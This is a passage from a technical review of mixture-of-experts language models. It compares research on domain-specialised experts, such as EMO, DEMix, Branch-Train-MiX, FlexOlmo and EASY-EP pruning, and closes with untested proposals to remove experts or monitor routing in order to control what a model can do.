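The loss has no term for documents or subjects, so a router could also minimize it by sending articles ("the", "a") to one expert and punctuation to another, as long as total use was even across experts. Shen and colleagues still found that expert use differed more between kinds of text with this loss than with a standard load-balancing loss.

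They then fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on Python code, adding a second loss that rewarded concentrating the work in fewer experts. Afterwards, they could remove 40% to 50% of the weights without lowering the model's score on programming problems. Removing whole layers instead visibly lowered the score. Most of their comparisons were with dense models, and they did not prune a standard mixture of experts in the same way.

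Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce the method and found that it did no better than a standard mixture. Its performance dropped sharply with fewer than 40% of the experts, which agrees with the original results. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the target task, before or after removing experts, whereas EMO's smaller sets work without fine-tuning.

### Experts assigned to labelled domains

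Other researchers chose the domains in advance, so they didn't have to find them. In *DEMIX Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained models with one expert for each of eight collections of text, including court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. Each document's label determined its expert, so the model needed no router during training.

These fixed domains proved too rigid. In the largest model, perplexity fell on computer science papers but rose from 13.8 to 14.6 on general web text, compared with a dense model that needed similar training time. Web text overlaps with most other subjects, so its expert could have benefited from their training data. Gururangan and colleagues therefore mixed the experts when running the model, weighting each by the probability that the text belongs to its domain:

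$$P(\text{domain } j\mid\text{text so far})\propto P(\text{text so far}\mid\text{domain } j)\,P(\text{domain } j)$$

If the medical expert assigns the text so far four times the probability that the news expert does, and no other expert fits, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. On eight new kinds of text, mixing the experts gave a perplexity of 17.0, compared with 21.1 for the best single expert and 17.1 for the better dense model. But as Shen and colleagues point out, computation grows with the number of experts when the domain is unknown.

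In the DEMix experiments, removing an expert mainly removed the ability it was trained for, which is clear evidence of modules. In the smallest model, deleting the legal expert raised perplexity on court opinions from 8.9 to 20.9, close to the 22.7 of a model that had never trained on them. However, the attention layers were trained on all the domains, so deleting an expert does not guarantee that the model has forgotten the material.

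In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) instead trained three separate copies of Llama-2 7B, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They then turned the feed-forward layers of these copies and of the original model into four experts, averaged the attention weights, and trained the combined model on all the data. Its average score on their tests was 47.9, compared with 44.5 for a dense model trained on the same data.

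The experts kept only part of their specialisation. With load balancing, the combined model often sent school mathematics problems to the code expert and the original Llama expert. Without it, the model relied heavily on the mathematics expert and hardly used the code expert. Training experts on clearly separate data therefore does not ensure that they keep separate roles after joint training.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) never trains the experts together, so organisations can contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each organisation trains one expert alongside a frozen public model, which helps the experts work together once they are combined. The finished model has one public expert and seven others on subjects such as news, code and academic papers.

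Adding the seven experts raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. Removing the news expert lowered the quality of generated news articles but hardly affected unrelated tasks. Because every other part of the model comes from public data or other contributors, deleting an expert also removes all influence of its data, which DEMix does not guarantee. A smaller version with four experts averaged 47.8. A standard mixture trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

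FlexOlmo saves less computation than most mixtures because it uses 20 billion of its 37 billion weights for each token. Like the other methods with labelled domains, it fixes the groups in advance. Bhagia and Min worked on FlexOlmo before EMO, and Ai2 gives the fixed groups as a reason for EMO's approach. Labels for a whole training collection are expensive and often ambiguous, and it is unclear which expert to use for a subject that the groups don't cover.

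### Pruning large models after ordinary training

EMO's results suggest that experts must learn during training to work in small groups. Experiments by Dong and colleagues challenge this, because removing half the experts from two large DeepSeek models caused almost no loss in the chosen domain, even though neither model had been trained with a rule like EMO's.

Their method, EASY-EP, needs about 25 sample questions and the model's own answers to them. For each token, an expert's score is

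$$g\,\lVert e\rVert\,(1-s),$$

where $g$ is the router's weight for the expert, $\lVert e\rVert$ is the length of the expert's output, and $s$ is the similarity between the token's vector before and after the routed experts change it. The method adds up the scores over all tokens and keeps the experts with the highest totals.

The first two factors measure how much the expert contributes. An expert with a router weight of 0.3 and an output of length 10 contributes 3, more than one with a weight of 0.6 and an output of length 2. The last factor counts tokens more heavily when the experts change them substantially. When Dong and colleagues kept a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's experts, the model scored 72.8 on competition mathematics with the full formula and 2.7 with the router's weights alone.

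The table shows averages over eight tests in mathematics, coding, science, medicine, finance and operating a computer. Both models have 256 routed experts per layer.

| Experts kept per layer | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 67.2 | 54.1 |
| 128, a separate set for each domain | 66.6 | 54.1 |
| 128, one set for all domains | 61.5 | 54.9 |
| 64, a separate set for each domain | 45.2 | 49.2 |
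| 128 at random | 17.4 | 21.8 |

Halving the number of experts also let DeepSeek-R1 run on one eight-processor machine instead of two. On the same total hardware, it produced 2.99 times as much text. Two copies now fitted where only one did before, so each copy was about 1.5 times as fast.

The pruned models lose much of their ability outside the domain they were pruned for. After pruning for mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.2 on competition problems, slightly above the full model's 77.1, but its score fell from 92.7 to 46.4 on a medical exam and from 40.5 to 3.5 for operating a computer. Performance also depends greatly on the sample text used to choose the experts. When Dong and colleagues used general web pages, the model solved none of the mathematics or coding problems.

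Several differences might explain why pruning worked so much better here than in the standard model that Wang, Bhagia and Min trained. The most obvious is the share of experts kept. DeepSeek-R1 also loses a third of its average score when it keeps only a quarter of its experts, but DeepSeek-V3-0324 loses just 9%, so the share kept cannot be the whole explanation.

The selection method is an unlikely explanation, because Wang, Bhagia and Min tried EASY-EP on their standard model too. EASY-EP helped when they kept many experts, but the scores still fell sharply when they kept few. With EMO, EASY-EP and the simpler ranking gave similar results.

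Size is a more plausible explanation. The DeepSeek models have almost 50 times as many weights as EMO and twice as many experts per layer. Dong and colleagues suggest that small experts in large models may store more distinct knowledge. A large model may also have more capacity than any one test requires. Training a large model with and without EMO's rule, then pruning both with EASY-EP, would separate the effect of the rule from that of size.

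Dong and colleagues also tested specialisation directly by removing the experts that ranked in the top half for only one domain. Removing the science experts lowered the science score from 70.9 to 59.1 but slightly raised the mathematics score. Removing the mathematics experts lowered the mathematics score from 77.1 to 67.3 and slightly raised the coding score.

A later study, *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026), reached a more sceptical conclusion about another standard model, which runs 8 of its 128 experts for each token. The study recorded in advance which abilities each family of experts was expected to serve, then removed each family and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random experts. Most of the apparent modularity disappeared. The amount of text routed to a family did not predict how much damage its removal caused or whether that damage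 was limited to one ability.

### Uses that nobody has tested yet

No independent replication or larger version of EMO appears to have been published by December 2026. The largest test is still the model with 14 billion weights, which solves only about one in eight GSM8K problems before fine-tuning. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how EMO would work on long reasoning or programming tasks. Dong and colleagues also found that removing three quarters of the experts harmed the reasoning model more than the other model they tested.

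A user might also ask for a program that analyses medical records, which needs both coding and medicine. Someone could load the experts for both, but Wang, Bhagia and Min did not test such combinations. Dong and colleagues tested a single set of experts for all their domains, and DeepSeek-R1's finance score fell from 82.1 to 58.0. A company that serves every subject at once would still have to keep nearly all the experts in memory.

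*Redundancy Meets Synergy* (2026) argues that experts should be chosen as a group rather than ranked individually, because two high-ranking experts may duplicate each other while two others may cancel out each other's errors. *DivMoE* (2026) uses nearly the opposite rule to EMO's, allowing each token at most one expert from each domain group. It argues that a single programming request contains ordinary description, reasoning about algorithms and exact syntax, which benefit from different experts. The two rules serve different purposes, since spreading a token's work across domains makes it harder to load only one domain's experts.

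Wang, Bhagia and Min also propose using EMO to control what a model can do. An application for children could leave out the experts associated with gambling or adult content, and a public service could restrict those for dangerous biology. Their experiments do not test this. They show that a small group of experts is sufficient for a subject, but control requires that removing the group also removes the ability.

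Removing the 16 experts that rank highest for biology may not erase what the model knows about biology. Because the pool size is random during training, an average document could use about 67 of the 127 routed experts, so much of what the model learns from a biology paper may lie outside those 16. The shared expert and the attention layers also learn from every document. A proper test would remove the biology experts, try to recover the knowledge with different prompts and a little fine-tuning, and compare the result with removing random experts.

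The last proposal is to monitor which experts a model uses. If a model answered a mathematics question mainly with experts for creative writing, a developer could treat that as a warning. Wang, Bhagia and Min have not measured how often such mismatches occur in correct answers and in wrong ones, so a developer could not tell whether a mismatch indicates an error or ordinary variation in routing.
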